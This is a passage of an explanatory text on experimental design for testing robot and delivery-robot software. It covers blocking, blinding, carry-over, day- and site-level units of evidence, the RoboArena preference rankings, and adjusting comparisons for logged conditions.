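Piepho, Malik and Williams (2026), in *An empirical comparison of systematic and randomized field experimental designs*, tested this with data from a 1911 wheat field in which all 500 plots had received the same treatment. They took stretches of 20 neighbouring plots, divided each stretch into four blocks and assigned five imaginary treatments, A to E, to the plots. Since the treatments did not exist, every significant difference was a false alarm, and a valid test at the 5% level should produce a false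 alarm in 5% of analyses.

| Layout | False alarms | Actual variance of a difference | Variance predicted by the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random | 5.2% | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| Randomised blocks | 5.0% | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Random, with balanced positions | 4.5% | 0.087 | 0.088 |
| Fixed mirrored order (ABCDE, EDCBA, ...) | 10.0% | 0.095 | 0.079 |
| Fixed repeated order (ABCDE, ABCDE, ...) | 1.7% | 0.065 | 0.089 |

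The random layouts produced about the right number of false alarms, and their predicted variances were almost exactly correct. The mirrored order, which resembles Student's, produced twice as many false alarms as it should have. The repeated order produced too few, so a real difference would have been harder to detect than necessary.

The two fixed-order percentages represent 12 and 2 false alarms in only 120 overlapping stretches, where a valid test would average 6, so they are weak evidence for the exact rates. But the mismatch between actual and predicted variance supports the same conclusion, and three other fields gave broadly similar results.

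The analysis did worse on single pairs of treatments. With the mirrored order, A and E differed "significantly" in 15.8% of analyses, and C and E in 1.7%. In this layout the A plots and the E plots cluster at opposite ends of the blocks, so A and E are further apart than most pairs, but the analysis uses the same noise estimate for every pair.

Student believed to the end of his life that the problem was more theoretical than practical, and that the gain in precision outweighed any loss of formal validity. Piepho and colleagues quote a later statistician, Terry Speed, who thought Student was right. Their own table partly supports Student. The repeated order was more precise than randomised blocks, with a variance about a fifth lower, but the mirrored order was less precise. An experimenter with only one trial could not have known whether the chosen order had improved precision or reduced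 it.

I would expect Student's argument to be weaker on a pavement than in a field.

Alternating between systems A and B on a fixed schedule can bias the comparison, because some street activity also follows a schedule. If the robot sets out every half hour and A always runs on the hour, just as a train arrives, A will meet the commuters every time. Student himself was much more open to randomisation in studies that involved people.

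The maker can combine balance with randomness. The third layout in the table was drawn at random from those that gave every treatment the same average position, and its false-alarm rate stayed close to 5%. It was no more precise than ordinary randomised blocks on this field. For the robot, the maker could toss a coin in each session to choose between ABBA and BAAB. Steady drift cancels in both patterns, and if A and B were identical, swapping the patterns would only reverse the sign of that session's difference. Ten sessions have $2^{10}$, or 1,024, equally likely sequences of tosses. The maker can calculate the average difference that each sequence would have given and count how many are at least as large as the observed one. If fewer than 5% are, the random choice of patterns is a poor explanation for the observed difference.

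### Running one system under two labels

The equivalent of the uniform wheat field is a test in which the labels "A" and "B" stand for the same software, so any difference between their results is a false alarm.

Abbas and Seraj (2026), in *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, ran such checks in a simulator while studying small edits to a robot policy. On one task, the unedited policy succeeded in 14 of 16 trials, but in only 8 when they reran it from the same 16 seeds. A paired test gave a p-value of 0.031, below the usual threshold of 0.05, although the policy had not changed. A valid test gives a false positive like this about once in 20 reruns, so one case doesn't show that the method was faulty, but anyone who had edited the policy between the two runs could easily have blamed the edit. Across their reruns, about a third of the paired outcomes changed. Abbas and Seraj recommend routinely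 rerunning the unedited policy and confirming any gain on new seeds.

One such test on the pavement would reveal only a gross fault, such as an attendant who treats the two labels differently. Checking whether the false-alarm rate is really 5% takes hundreds of comparisons. The maker may already have the data in its log from a year of service with software A. It can take stretches of the log, label the trips "A" and "B" according to a proposed schedule, run the planned analysis and count how often it finds a difference. Each such finding is a false alarm, because the software was the same on every trip. A schedule that produces too many false alarms would be a poor choice for the real test. The stretches must not include a software update, and their trips should be spaced roughly as they will be in the test.

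### Keeping the testers from tilting the result

Robot laboratories have adopted much of this under the name A/B testing. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* grouped its runs into bundles. In each bundle, every policy ran once from the same start condition, in random order, and the evaluator did not know which policy was running. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) likewise tested all the policies from one start condition before moving to the next. This spreads changes in light, wear and the operator's attention about equally over the policies.

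Tossing a coin doesn't prevent bias if the person running the test knows the result. That person can still place an object where a policy performs best or score a doubtful run generously. Cowling lists this among the limitations of the lighting experiment, in which one operator who knew the conditions both placed the ball and scored the runs. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that evaluators test the policies in mixed order without knowing which is which, and that they match the start states.

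They also recommend that the people who demonstrate a task to the robot not evaluate the robot, because demonstrators learn how to arrange the scene so that it succeeds. For the delivery robot, the engineer who tuned B should not decide exactly where each trip starts.

In *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn*, Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2026) combined most of these measures in a test of five policies, with 420 trials in 28 blocks. The policies had anonymous labels and took turns going first. Within a block, the instruction, the object layout and the random numbers used to generate the policies' movements stayed the same. To calculate confidence intervals, Kim and colleagues resampled whole blocks rather than single trials, so that results from the same conditions stayed together. Blind comparison also works across laboratories. In *RoboArena* (2025), a central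 server sends each evaluator two unnamed, randomly chosen policies.

Blinding is harder on a street. A colleague can load the software without telling the attendant which version it is, but the attendant may recognize B because it brakes earlier or keeps further to the left. After each trip, the maker can ask the attendant to guess the version. If attendants are right much more than half the time, their decisions to press the stop button are suspect as evidence, and distances measured by an independent sensor deserve more weight.

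### When shared conditions help and when they hurt

If A and B run in the same rain, their results are no longer independent of each other. Snyder and colleagues warn in an appendix that this can make a statistical test overconfident. The reason lies in the formula for the variance of a difference,

$$\operatorname{Var}(R_B-R_A)=\operatorname{Var}(R_B)+\operatorname{Var}(R_A)-2\operatorname{Cov}(R_A,R_B),$$

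where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two results in a block. The covariance is positive if the systems tend to do well and badly in the same blocks, and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly.

In the earlier example, each score had a variance of $4+1=5$, and the shared block effect gave the two scores a covariance of 4. The variance of the difference within a block was therefore $5+5-8=2$, compared with 10 for unrelated trips. A test that ignored the pairing would use 10, so it would almost never raise a false alarm but would miss many real improvements.

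When the covariance is negative, a test that ignores the pairing underestimates the variance of the difference. For example, if the sun is low in half the blocks and high in the other half, and A has an event in every low-sun block and no others while B has one in every high-sun block and no others, both versions have an event rate of 50%. Each result has a variance of 0.25, so a test that ignored the pairing would use 0.5 as the variance of the difference. Because the covariance is −0.25, the true variance is 1. With many blocks, a test at the nominal 5% level would declare a difference about 17% of the time, even though the two event rates are equal.

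An update to existing software will probably share most of its predecessor's weaknesses, which makes positive covariance between their results likely. Negative covariance is more plausible if the two systems use different sensors. It is an extreme case of an interaction, in which the difference between systems changes with the conditions. An average difference is then of limited use, and the maker should also report the difference in each condition.

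Snyder and colleagues offer a simple correction for data already collected from shared conditions. For each start condition, testers pick one system at random, keep its result and discard the others. The remaining results are independent, but with $N$ conditions and $K$ systems, each system keeps only about $N/K$ results. With 100 blocks and two systems, A and B, each system would keep about 50. Snyder and colleagues call this inefficient and did not apply it to their own data, where they expected the effect to be small.

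A paired analysis avoids the loss by calculating one difference per block and estimating the noise from how much those differences vary, which already includes the covariance, whether positive or negative. The blocks must still be independent, which is doubtful if several come from the same afternoon.

For yes-or-no results, the usual paired method is McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs in which the two systems had different outcomes. *Mulligan*, a study of how to choose training situations for robots, compared policies trained with a new method and a standard one on a task that involved inserting a marker. The testers ran both from the same start states, blind and interleaved, and collected 300 pairs over several rounds of training. The new method succeeded in 138 trials and the standard one in 103. Only the new method succeeded in 78 pairs, and only the standard one did in 43. If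 the methods were equally good, each of these 121 pairs would be like a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.0019.

With the same counts, analyzing the trials as pairs instead of as two unrelated sets of 300 reduces the standard error of the difference from 4.0 to 3.6 percentage points, which is about 18% less variance. The covariance was positive but modest, so sharing start states made the test somewhat more efficient, but nowhere near five times as efficient.

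### When the first trip changes the second

Blocking works best when the two trips are close together, but then the first can affect the second, which is called carry-over. In 1939, the statistician Frank Yates warned of a similar problem in field trials, where neighbouring plots with different treatments can compete with each other.

Suppose A passes people too closely. Pedestrians who have just met it may step well aside for the next robot, which makes B's trip easier. After a trip in which B keeps its distance from people, nobody steps aside for A. Carry-over can also occur inside the machine, for example if A's driving style leaves the motors hotter.

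Let $c_A$ be the effect that A leaves on the following trip and $c_B$ the effect that B leaves. Blocks in the order AB now show a difference of $\delta+d+c_A$, and blocks in the order BA show $\delta-d-c_B$. With equal numbers of each, the average is

$$\delta+\frac{c_A-c_B}{2}.$$

Carry-over cancels out if both versions have the same effect on the next trip. If A's rudeness lowers the next trip's event rate by 2 percentage points and B has no such effect, the maker will find B 1 point safer than it really is. Adding more blocks won't remove this error. Testing one system under two labels won't reveal it either, because the carry-over is then the same for both labels.

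A longer gap between the two trips in a block gives pedestrians time to leave and motors time to cool, but the light and the crowd also change, so the maker loses some of the benefit of the block. Sending the second robot down a similar parallel street has the same drawback. Alternatively, the maker can compare only the first trips of the blocks. A coin toss decided which version went first, so this comparison is fair as long as the previous block has left no effect, but it discards half the data and the pairing.

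The maker can also measure carry-over. In the sequence AABBA, each version follows itself once and follows the other once. The maker can repeat this sequence and its swapped version, BBAAB, on many days to check whether A does better after B than after A. The estimate will be noisy because it depends on differences between differences.

None of these remedies works if the effect lasts for weeks. Residents who have learned from A that delivery robots don't stop will keep out of B's way too, especially if the two versions look identical. Alternating the versions on one street would then show how B performs among people used to A, which may be quite different from how it performs once every robot runs B. To measure B's performance in that second case, the maker would have to use only one version in each district for months at a time. A test with thousands of deliveries might then have only a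 handful of districts to compare.

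## Treating days and sites as the units of evidence

Thousands of deliveries can also come from just a few days. Suppose the delivery robot makes 50 trips on one foggy Tuesday and has a safety event on 12 of them. (All figures for the delivery robot in this section are invented.) The maker can estimate that day's event rate at 24%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. It knows much less about the rate on foggy days in general, because on the next one the fog may be thinner, the schools may be closed, or someone may have cleaned the camera, and the rate could be 5%.

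Fifty trips on one foggy day are one sample of fog because they share most of their conditions. The maker would mainly learn more about that day from a fifty-first trip. Even five trips on a second foggy day would give it a first hint of how much foggy days differ.

The independent unit is the smallest piece of a test that gives separate evidence, and it depends on the claim. It is the trip for a claim about one particular Tuesday, the day for a claim about foggy days, and probably the city for a claim about cities where the robot has never worked. Counting trips as independent evidence for a claim about days is a mistake that ecologists call pseudoreplication.

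### What 500 trips are worth

Suppose that each trip's result is the sum of a long-run average, an effect of the day with variance $\sigma_d^2$, and a residual with variance $\sigma_e^2$. If the robot makes $m$ trips on each of $D$ days, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma_d^2}{D}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{Dm}.$$

Extra trips on the same days shrink only the second term. The correlation between two trips on the same day is $\rho=\sigma_d^2/(\sigma_d^2+\sigma_e^2)$, the share of the variance that comes from the day. The variance above is then the variance for $Dm$ independent trips, multiplied by the design effect:

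$$1+(m-1)\rho .$$

Dividing the number of trips by the design effect gives the number of independent trips that would be equally informative. For 500 trips and a correlation of 0.1, the results are:

| Days | Trips per day | Design effect | Equivalent independent trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 50.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 50 | 5.9 | 85 |
| 50 | 10 | 1.9 | 263 |
| 250 | 2 | 1.1 | 455 |

With ten days, no number of trips would be worth more than $10/0.1=100$ independent ones.

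If 30 of the 500 trips had a safety event, the event rate is 6%. Treating the trips as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±2.1 percentage points. Accounting for the grouping of trips into ten days widens it to about ±5.8 points, partly because of the design effect and partly because ten days give only a rough estimate of how much days vary. If the same number of trips were spread over 50 days, the interval would be about ±2.9 points.

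When an event happens on an average of 6% of trips, even a correlation of 0.1 between trips on the same day means that the daily rates have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, so many days have almost no events and a few have very many. If the standard deviation were 2.4 points, the correlation would be 0.01, and 500 trips over ten days would give as much information as about 336 independent trips. The maker should therefore estimate the correlation from its own records, such as a year's log of software A. A ten-day test is too short for this, since after ten mild days the maker could easily conclude that the day doesn't matter.

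Neighbouring days aren't fully independent, because a cold spell or a school holiday can last all week. Ten days scattered over the year usually provide more evidence than ten in a row.

The simplest safe analysis is to calculate one event rate per day and treat those daily rates as the data. Their spread already includes the day effects, so the analyst doesn't need to know the correlation between results from the same day. The same approach works for comparing A with B in blocks. Blocking removes the day's shared effect, but B's advantage may still vary from day to day, so the analyst calculates one difference per day and estimates the uncertainty from their spread.

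### Split-plot designs

Testers can change the software in a minute, but they have to wait for rain. Farm researchers had a similar problem with treatments that were practical only over a large area. The American Coatings Association's *Hard to Change Factors in a Designed Experiment* (2018) traces the usual solution, the split-plot design, to agriculture. The experimenter applies one treatment to a large piece of land, called a whole plot, and tests the other treatments on subplots inside it.

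In a robot test the day can serve as the whole plot and the trips as the subplots. The weather changes between days and the software changes within them. Suppose that the maker tests on ten dry days and ten wet ones, with ten trips by A and ten by B each day, and scores every trip on a continuous scale. Let the day effects have a variance of 1 within each kind of weather, and the residuals a variance of 8. The comparison of A with B and the comparison of wet with dry both set 200 trips against 200 others, but they are not equally precise:

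$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{B}-\text{A})=\frac{2\times 8}{200}=0.08,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\text{wet}-\text{dry})=2\left(\frac{1}{10}+\frac{8}{200}\right)=0.28 .$$

The weather comparison has 3.5 times the variance of the software comparison, because it depends on the 20 days as well as the 400 trips. Anderson, in *Design of Experiments (DoE)*, describes the drawback of a split-plot design as a loss of power to detect effects. The tradeoff suits the robot maker, since its main question is about software. The maker can also test whether B's advantage is larger in wet weather. The variance of that estimate is 0.32, all of it from the residuals, because the day effects cancel there too (assuming that B's advantage is the same on all days with the same weather).

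The maker can't assign wet weather to days at random, as a farmer can assign irrigation to fields. The wet days may also be winter days, with less light and fewer pedestrians, and these differences could confound the comparison of wet with dry. The comparison of A with B avoids this problem as long as their order within each day is random.

The maker controls some slow factors, such as the robot's tyres. Stat-Ease's *Randomized vs. Split-Plot Designs* uses the example of a kiln, which cools too slowly for an experimenter to change its temperature before every run. The experimenter can change it less often, but still has to reset it several times. If the maker fitted summer tyres for one week and winter tyres for the next, it would have one sample of each, however many trips the robot made. Tossing a coin every morning to choose the tyres would take some work in the garage, but it would produce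 a usable comparison.

Defence testing has an example with a similar layout. *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* (Medlin, Haman and colleagues, 2019), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American non-profit research organisation, is about test data that come in groups. Its example, as described in an article of the same title in the trade publication Mobility Engineering Technology, is a drone's radar that reports the positions of targets at sea. The testers want to compare the radar's errors with a requirement of 250 m. They plan to collect six days of data over a month, measuring at a range of distances from the target. Errors on the same day tend to be alike because the sea and the air change from day to day. Days 1 and 2 seem to have had the best conditions for the radar.

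Medlin and colleagues compare distances within days, as a farm trial compares varieties of seed within fields. Their mixed-effects model gives each day its own deviation from the overall average and estimates the variation between days separately from the variation within them, so the conclusions can apply beyond the six days of the test. More flights on those days would have shown more precisely how the error grows with distance, but the estimate of the average error would still have depended on six samples of sea and weather.

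### Robots that nobody resets

A laboratory tester normally resets everything between trials, which helps keep one trial from affecting another. Robots at work have no such reset. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes seven simulated factory tasks in which the scene carries over from one job to the next. In one task, the robot moves crates from a pallet to a conveyor belt. If it drops a crate in the wrong place, the crate stays there and may obstruct later jobs.

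A simple calculation in the paper shows why this matters. A robot that succeeds at 95% of single jobs completes 20 in a row only 36% of the time, and one that succeeds at 99% does so 82% of the time. Both figures assume that the jobs are independent, and a persistent scene can break that assumption. In an extreme case, 5% of runs go wrong at the start and fail at every job, while the rest have no failures. The success rate per job is still 95%, but 95% of runs are now perfect instead of 36%. The rate per job alone therefore cannot distinguish this robot from one whose failures are independent.

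*HolidayFactory 1.0* therefore makes the run the unit of analysis and warns that treating jobs as independent would understate the uncertainty. Cluster-robust estimates allow for dependence within groups, but they can be unreliable when there are few runs. Nobody knows yet how many runs it takes to tell two policies apart on these tasks, because the company, Holiday Robotics, has not compared any. Its event records include something close to a safety event. In the stamping-press task, a hand inside the die while the press is away from its home position counts as a violation, and a single violation fails any run that has to reach a target number of jobs to pass.

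In *ScaleEvals*, Sandhu, Sick and colleagues (2026) carried out more than 3,000 runs on real robot arms without resetting the scene between runs. An AI model looks at the objects on the table and writes a task that the current scene allows. The policy attempts the task, and an AI model grades the video. The next task starts with the objects wherever they ended up. This reduced human work per 100 runs from four hours to five minutes, and each station completed 23 runs an hour, compared with about 15 in manual testing.

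Because the policies were tested on different tasks, Sandhu and colleagues paired runs that were similar in difficulty, actions and objects, then used these pairs to rank five policies. The ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with scores from a manual test with resets. That correlation is based on only five policies, but the two methods ranked only one pair of policies differently. The reset-free test rated those two policies 3 points apart, with a standard error of 16 on each rating, so the disagreement means little.

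Dependence between runs is a more serious problem. A policy can make its own next task harder by pushing a cup against a wall, or easier by tidying up. If the policies take turns in the same scene, each starts from the scene the other left, which is a form of carry-over. If each has its own session, any difference between the sessions will look like a difference between the policies. Sandhu and colleagues used separate sessions with the same initial scene for their main comparison and added 530 runs in which the policies alternated. They acknowledge that alternation and matching reduce the dependence but do not remove it, and they recommend the method for screening policies before a controlled manual test. Their standard errors may also be too small, because the ranking model treats the matched pairs as independent.

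The automated grader agreed with human reviewers on about 91% of the individual steps, but its errors tended to be lenient, and the reviewers rejected about a third of the steps it had marked as achieved. Correcting this lowered every policy's score but didn't change their order. A ranking is therefore still usable despite this bias, but a safety rate is not, because a grader that was equally lenient about near misses would make every version of the delivery software look safer than it is.

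For the delivery robot, one unit might be all the trips between two visits to the depot for charging and cleaning, because a smeared lens or a low battery affects every trip until the next visit.

### Spreading trials over sites

Sites resemble days in that trials at the same site share conditions. A common model for a test at several sites is

$$y_{ijk}=\mu+a_i+s_j+(as)_{ij}+e_{ijk},$$

where $y_{ijk}$ is the score of system $i$ in its $k$-th trial at site $j$. The terms on the right are the overall average $\mu$, the effect $a_i$ of the system, the effect $s_j$ of the site, the interaction $(as)_{ij}$ between them, and the residual $e_{ijk}$. A site with narrow pavements might lower every system's score, and this belongs to $s_j$. If narrow pavements are particularly bad for B, the extra loss belongs to $(as)_{ij}$. Werner uses the same model for crops, with varieties in place of systems.

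When A and B make equally many trials at every site, $s_j$ cancels from the difference between them, but the interaction doesn't. Let $\sigma_I^2$ be the variance of the interaction terms, $S$ the number of sites and $n$ the total number of trials per system. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y_B-\bar y_A)=2\left(\frac{\sigma_I^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}\right).$$

With an interaction variance of 1, a residual variance of 8 and 32 trials per system, the number of sites has a large effect:

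| Sites | Trials per system at each site | Variance of the difference | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 2.5 | Not available |
| 4 | 8 | 1.0 | ±3.2 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.625 | ±1.7 |
| 32 | 1 | 0.5625 | ±1.5 |

The margin falls faster than the drop in variance alone would explain, because four sites provide only four differences for estimating the spread. With a single site, the maker can't estimate the spread at all. To reduce the variance to 0.625 with only four sites, each system would need 128 trials instead of 32.

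Fisher had already reached this conclusion for farms. Piepho (2026), in *Fisher's ideas and the design of field experiments in agronomy and plant breeding*, explains that Fisher used the interaction between treatments and environments to measure the error in comparing treatments. If the interaction is large, the number of sites matters more than the precision at each one. An experiment may show that farms differ, Fisher wrote, but "we have no means of reproducing such different conditions at will". The farms in the experiment stand for others the experimenter will never see, so the variation from farm to farm is the relevant measure of uncertainty. This reasoning applies equally well to pavements.

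Werner gives breeders some rough numbers. A programme with up to five sites can gain a lot by adding one more. Eight to ten sites are a reasonable target for many programmes, and going beyond 15 adds little. More than three or four repeats at each site are rarely worthwhile. The figures for sites come from a simulation of a single measured trait in 300 varieties. A robot maker who counts rare events will usually have much more residual noise and need many more trials per site.

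The best number also depends on what a new site costs. Suppose that opening a site costs as much as $c$ pairs of trips, with one trip by A and one by B in each pair. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest with

$$r=\sqrt{c\,\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_I^2}}$$

pairs per site. With the variances above and a site that costs as much as 50 pairs, $r$ is 20. If sites cost almost nothing to open, the maker should visit as many as it can and make one pair of trips at each.

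Adding sites doesn't make up for testing in only one season. Fisher's example was an experiment on ten farms over five years, and in Piepho's version of the model, treatments interact separately with farms and with seasons. If the interaction between software and season has a variance of 0.5, testing within one season adds $2\times0.5=1$ to the variance of the difference. With sixteen sites, the variance would then be 1.625 instead of 0.625, and the added 1 would remain even with a thousand sites.

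### The average effect and the next site

Suppose that higher scores mean greater safety and that B scores an average of 2 points higher than A over 16 sites. The 95% interval for the average difference is about 0.3 to 3.7, so B appears to be safer across the population of sites. But a city council considering the robot wants to know whether B will be safer on the city's pavements.

The difference at a new site varies around the average because of the interaction. Each system has its own interaction term, so this adds $2\sigma_I^2$:

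$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{new site})=2\sigma_I^2+2\left(\frac{\sigma_I^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}\right).$$

With 16 sites, the variance for a new site is 2.625, and the 95% range for the true difference there is roughly −1.5 to 5.5, so the council can't rule out that B would be worse. Testing at many more sites would make the average very precise, but the variance for a new site would never fall below 2. Even if the maker knew that the average difference was exactly 2 points, it would still expect B to be worse than A at about 8% of sites. Medical statisticians who combine the results of several trials often report both a confidence interval for the average and a prediction interval for a new trial.

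The form of the interaction also matters. Werner distinguishes interactions that change only the size of a difference from those that reverse it, and describes reversals as common in crops. If B is better everywhere but by different amounts, the maker can release it everywhere. If B is better in suburbs but worse in old town centres, the average could still favour B, and releasing it everywhere would raise the risk for people in those centres.

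Plant breeders sometimes respond by dividing the target population into zones within which the interaction is small. Piepho traces this idea to a 1963 proposal by the geneticists Comstock and Moll. The robot maker could do the same and keep A in the old towns until it has improved B. It should define the zones before seeing the results, because with 16 sites it can nearly always find some grouping in which A happened to do better.

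### Sites that were easy to reach

All these formulas assume that the test sites are like a random sample of the places where the robot will work. But a maker tends to choose streets near its depot, where the pavements are wide and the council is cooperative.

Suppose B lowers the event rate by 4 percentage points on wide pavements and makes no difference on narrow ones. If three quarters of the robot's routes have narrow pavements, the average improvement is 1 point. A test on the wide pavements near the depot will show a 4-point improvement, and testing on more wide pavements will only make the maker more confident in that figure.

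Medical researchers face the same problem in multi-centre trials, in which many hospitals test the same treatments. They usually randomise patients within each hospital, so a hospital with sicker patients can't bias the comparison. But hospitals often join because they have research staff and plenty of suitable patients, and a small rural hospital may have neither. So the comparison can be fair in every hospital that took part and still give the wrong average effect for hospitals in general.

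To avoid this, the maker can list all the routes in its target conditions, sort them by type and draw some at random from each type. It will have to drop a few because a landlord or council refuses permission. The maker should record these refusals and check what the places have in common, as they may well be the most crowded ones.

### RoboArena

*RoboArena*, which seven academic institutions ran in 2025, is probably the largest test of this kind for robot policies. Every institution had the same model of robot arm, mounted on a movable table, but evaluators could choose any scene and task. Laboratories usually standardise the test instead, by all using the same objects, lighting and camera positions.

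Evaluators compared two unnamed policies at a time, drawn at random from a pool of seven. For each comparison, the evaluator arranged a scene, wrote an instruction, and ran both policies one after the other from closely matched start conditions. These conditions could differ between comparisons and between laboratories. The evaluator then gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, stated which was better, and explained why in writing.

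The evaluators made 612 comparisons. After each one, they also ran the other five policies on the same task, which brought the total to 4,284 runs. The researchers ranked the policies by their average progress scores across all these runs, and could use this ranking as a reference to check rankings based on much less data.

To turn the preferences into a ranking, *RoboArena* starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy an ability $\theta$ and sets

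$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}.$$

Two policies of equal ability each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison, and an advantage of 1 gives the stronger policy a 73% chance. The model assumes that all comparisons happen under identical conditions, which is clearly false here. A task so hard that both policies fail provides little evidence about which is better.

The researchers therefore added hidden categories of task. Each category $t$ has a frequency $\nu_t$ and a difficulty $\tau_t$, and each policy has an offset $\psi$ for the tasks it finds unusually easy or hard. Writing $\sigma$ for the S-shaped function in the first formula, the probability that A succeeds and B fails is

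$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sum_t \nu_t\,\sigma(\theta_A+\psi_{A,t}-\tau_t)\,\bigl[1-\sigma(\theta_B+\psi_{B,t}-\tau_t)\bigr].$$

The offsets are interactions between policies and conditions, like $(as)_{ij}$ in the model for sites. An algorithm infers the categories without labels, alternating between estimating which category each comparison probably belongs to and updating the other values. By default it uses 60 categories, so seven policies have 420 offsets, which is a lot to estimate from 612 comparisons. The algorithm therefore penalises large offsets, and it may be unwise to rely much on any single one.

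The researchers compared the *RoboArena* rankings with those from a conventional test of the same seven policies, with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy. The *RoboArena* rankings agreed with the reference much better than the conventional ones did, and the version with hidden categories did best. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking, and they took roughly as much effort as the conventional test.

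This is good evidence that variety matters more than exact repetition when a test is supposed to cover many situations. But the comparison somewhat favored *RoboArena*. The reference ranking came from scenes and tasks that the *RoboArena* evaluators had chosen, and it included the runs on which they had based their preferences. The conventional test had to predict performance on tasks that other people had chosen. A reference ranking from tasks that neither method had used would have been more convincing.

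The evaluators' choices also define the population that the ranking describes. They picked tasks that seemed suitable in laboratories that owned this robot, rather than drawing tasks at random from the work that people want robots to do. The 612 comparisons also came from only seven institutions, so they are not 612 independent pieces of evidence. With about 87 comparisons at each institution and a correlation of 0.05 within institutions (an invented figure), they would provide about as much evidence as 115 independent comparisons.

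*RoboArena* acknowledges that free choice also makes it difficult to vary only one condition, such as the camera angle or the position of an object, because everything may change between comparisons. A maker who wants to know whether glare causes collisions would learn little from a thousand comparisons in which the room, the task and the evaluator changed along with the glare. The paper recommends smaller targeted tests for such questions.

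### What a ranking by preference leaves out about safety

The evaluators said which policy they preferred and chose their own criteria. In 11% of comparisons, their preference disagreed with the progress scores. Often the scores were equal and the evaluator favoured the policy that moved more quickly or decisively. One evaluator preferred a policy for its "rapid movements" and called the other sluggish. On a pavement, a robot might seem sluggish because it had slowed down for a child.

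Preferences also measure policies only relative to each other. In the Bradley–Terry model, adding the same amount to every policy's score $\theta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If every policy became equally more dangerous, the ranking could stay the same. Such a ranking can show a maker that people prefer B to A, but not whether either is fit for use on a street.

Rare harm hardly affects the ranking. If B wins 70% of its comparisons and injures someone once in 10,000 runs, a test with a few hundred comparisons will almost certainly rank it first. *RoboArena* also screens new policies. A specially trained evaluator runs each one on a few scenes, ready to step in, and only policies that pass enter the pool. This is a sensible way to protect the robots, but the ranking then covers only policies that have passed a safety check, and the check does not estimate how often a policy causes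 harm.

The written comments contain some of the missing information. The researchers had a language model summarise the comments on the strongest of the seven policies. According to the summary, common failures included collisions with cabinets and shelves, and the policy moved even when instructed to do nothing. The policy still ranked first, although both behaviours are relevant to safety.

The design would suit a safety test if the evaluators recorded different things. The delivery robot's maker could send A and B in random order to operators in many cities, without saying which is which, to run on routes drawn at random from each operator's list. The operators would count safety events by the same written definition and log how many pedestrians the robot passed. They could still say which version they preferred, but the maker would analyse those preferences separately and treat the city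 as the unit of evidence.

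## Adjusting for conditions that were recorded but not controlled

A researcher who wants to compare the crash rates of driverless taxis and human drivers has only the records, because no city assigns car journeys between them at random. The taxi company decides where and when its cars work, and people drive wherever they need to go. The delivery robot's maker is in a similar position if it switched every robot from version A to version B in March and now wants to compare B's first six months with A's last six. It can still adjust the comparison, which means using the recorded conditions to estimate what it would have found if both versions had met the same conditions.

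### What to log with each trip

The maker has to design the log before it knows which conditions matter. For a pavement robot, a sensible minimum is:

| Condition | What to record |
|---|---|
| Rain | Rate in millimetres per hour |
| Visibility | Distance in metres at which a dark object fades into the fog |
| Illuminance | Light level in lux at the robot, plus the camera's exposure setting |
| Surface | Material and slope, and whether it is dry, wet or icy |
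| Traffic | Pedestrians and cyclists per minute, counted independently of the software under test |
| Software | Exact version, settings and map, and any help from a remote operator |

The log should also include time and place, because they are partial proxies for causes that nobody measures, such as the school run or closing time at a pub.

Uneventful trips need the same records as trips with an incident. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Minimum Dataset Specification*, a proposal for monitoring automated vehicles in service, recommends what data to keep and what thresholds should trigger recording. Triggers save storage, but if a robot records rain only when it brakes hard, the maker can't work out how many trips it made in the rain. Staff should also log which trips they cancelled and why.

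### Reweighting, matching and regression

Suppose a driverless fleet works mostly at night, while people in the same city drive mostly by day. (The figures are invented, and the rates are crashes per million miles.)

| Time | Fleet miles | Fleet crashes | Fleet rate | Human miles | Human crashes | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 4 million | 8 | 2.0 | 90 million | 270 | 3.0 |
| Night | 6 million | 24 | 4.0 | 10 million | 80 | 8.0 |
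| All | 10 million | 32 | 3.2 | 100 million | 350 | 3.5 |

The fleet's overall rate is only 9% lower than the human rate, although it is 33% lower by day and 50% lower at night.

Reweighting keeps the two human rates but averages them using the fleet's mix of day and night, as the maker did earlier with the shares of trips in service. The human rate becomes $0.4\times3+0.6\times8=6.0$, and the fleet's 3.2 is 47% lower. The researcher could instead apply the human mix to the fleet, whose rate would then be 2.2, 37% below the human 3.5. Both answers are correct, the first for the journeys the fleet makes now and the second for what would happen if it took over everyone's driving.

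Matching means finding human driving under the same conditions as each piece of fleet driving and leaving out the rest. At the human rates, 4 million daytime miles and 6 million night-time miles would have led to 12 and 48 crashes. The fleet had 32 crashes instead of 60, again 47% fewer. Matching is more useful for single trips. The robot's maker could pair each of B's trips with one of A's on the same street, in similar light and rain, after deciding how similar the trips must be. A strict rule makes the pairs more comparable but leaves more trips unmatched, and the conclusion doesn't cover those trips.

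Regression fits an equation to all the data at once. For crash counts, a common choice is

$$\log(\text{expected crashes})=\log(\text{miles})+a+b\cdot\text{fleet}+c\cdot\text{night},$$

where "fleet" is 1 for the fleet and 0 for human drivers, and "night" is 1 at night and 0 by day. The number $e^b$ is the ratio of the fleet's crash rate to the human rate at the same time of day. Here it comes to 0.54, or 46% lower. This differs slightly from 47% because the equation assumes that the fleet has the same proportional advantage by day and at night. Another term, for fleet and night together, would remove that assumption.

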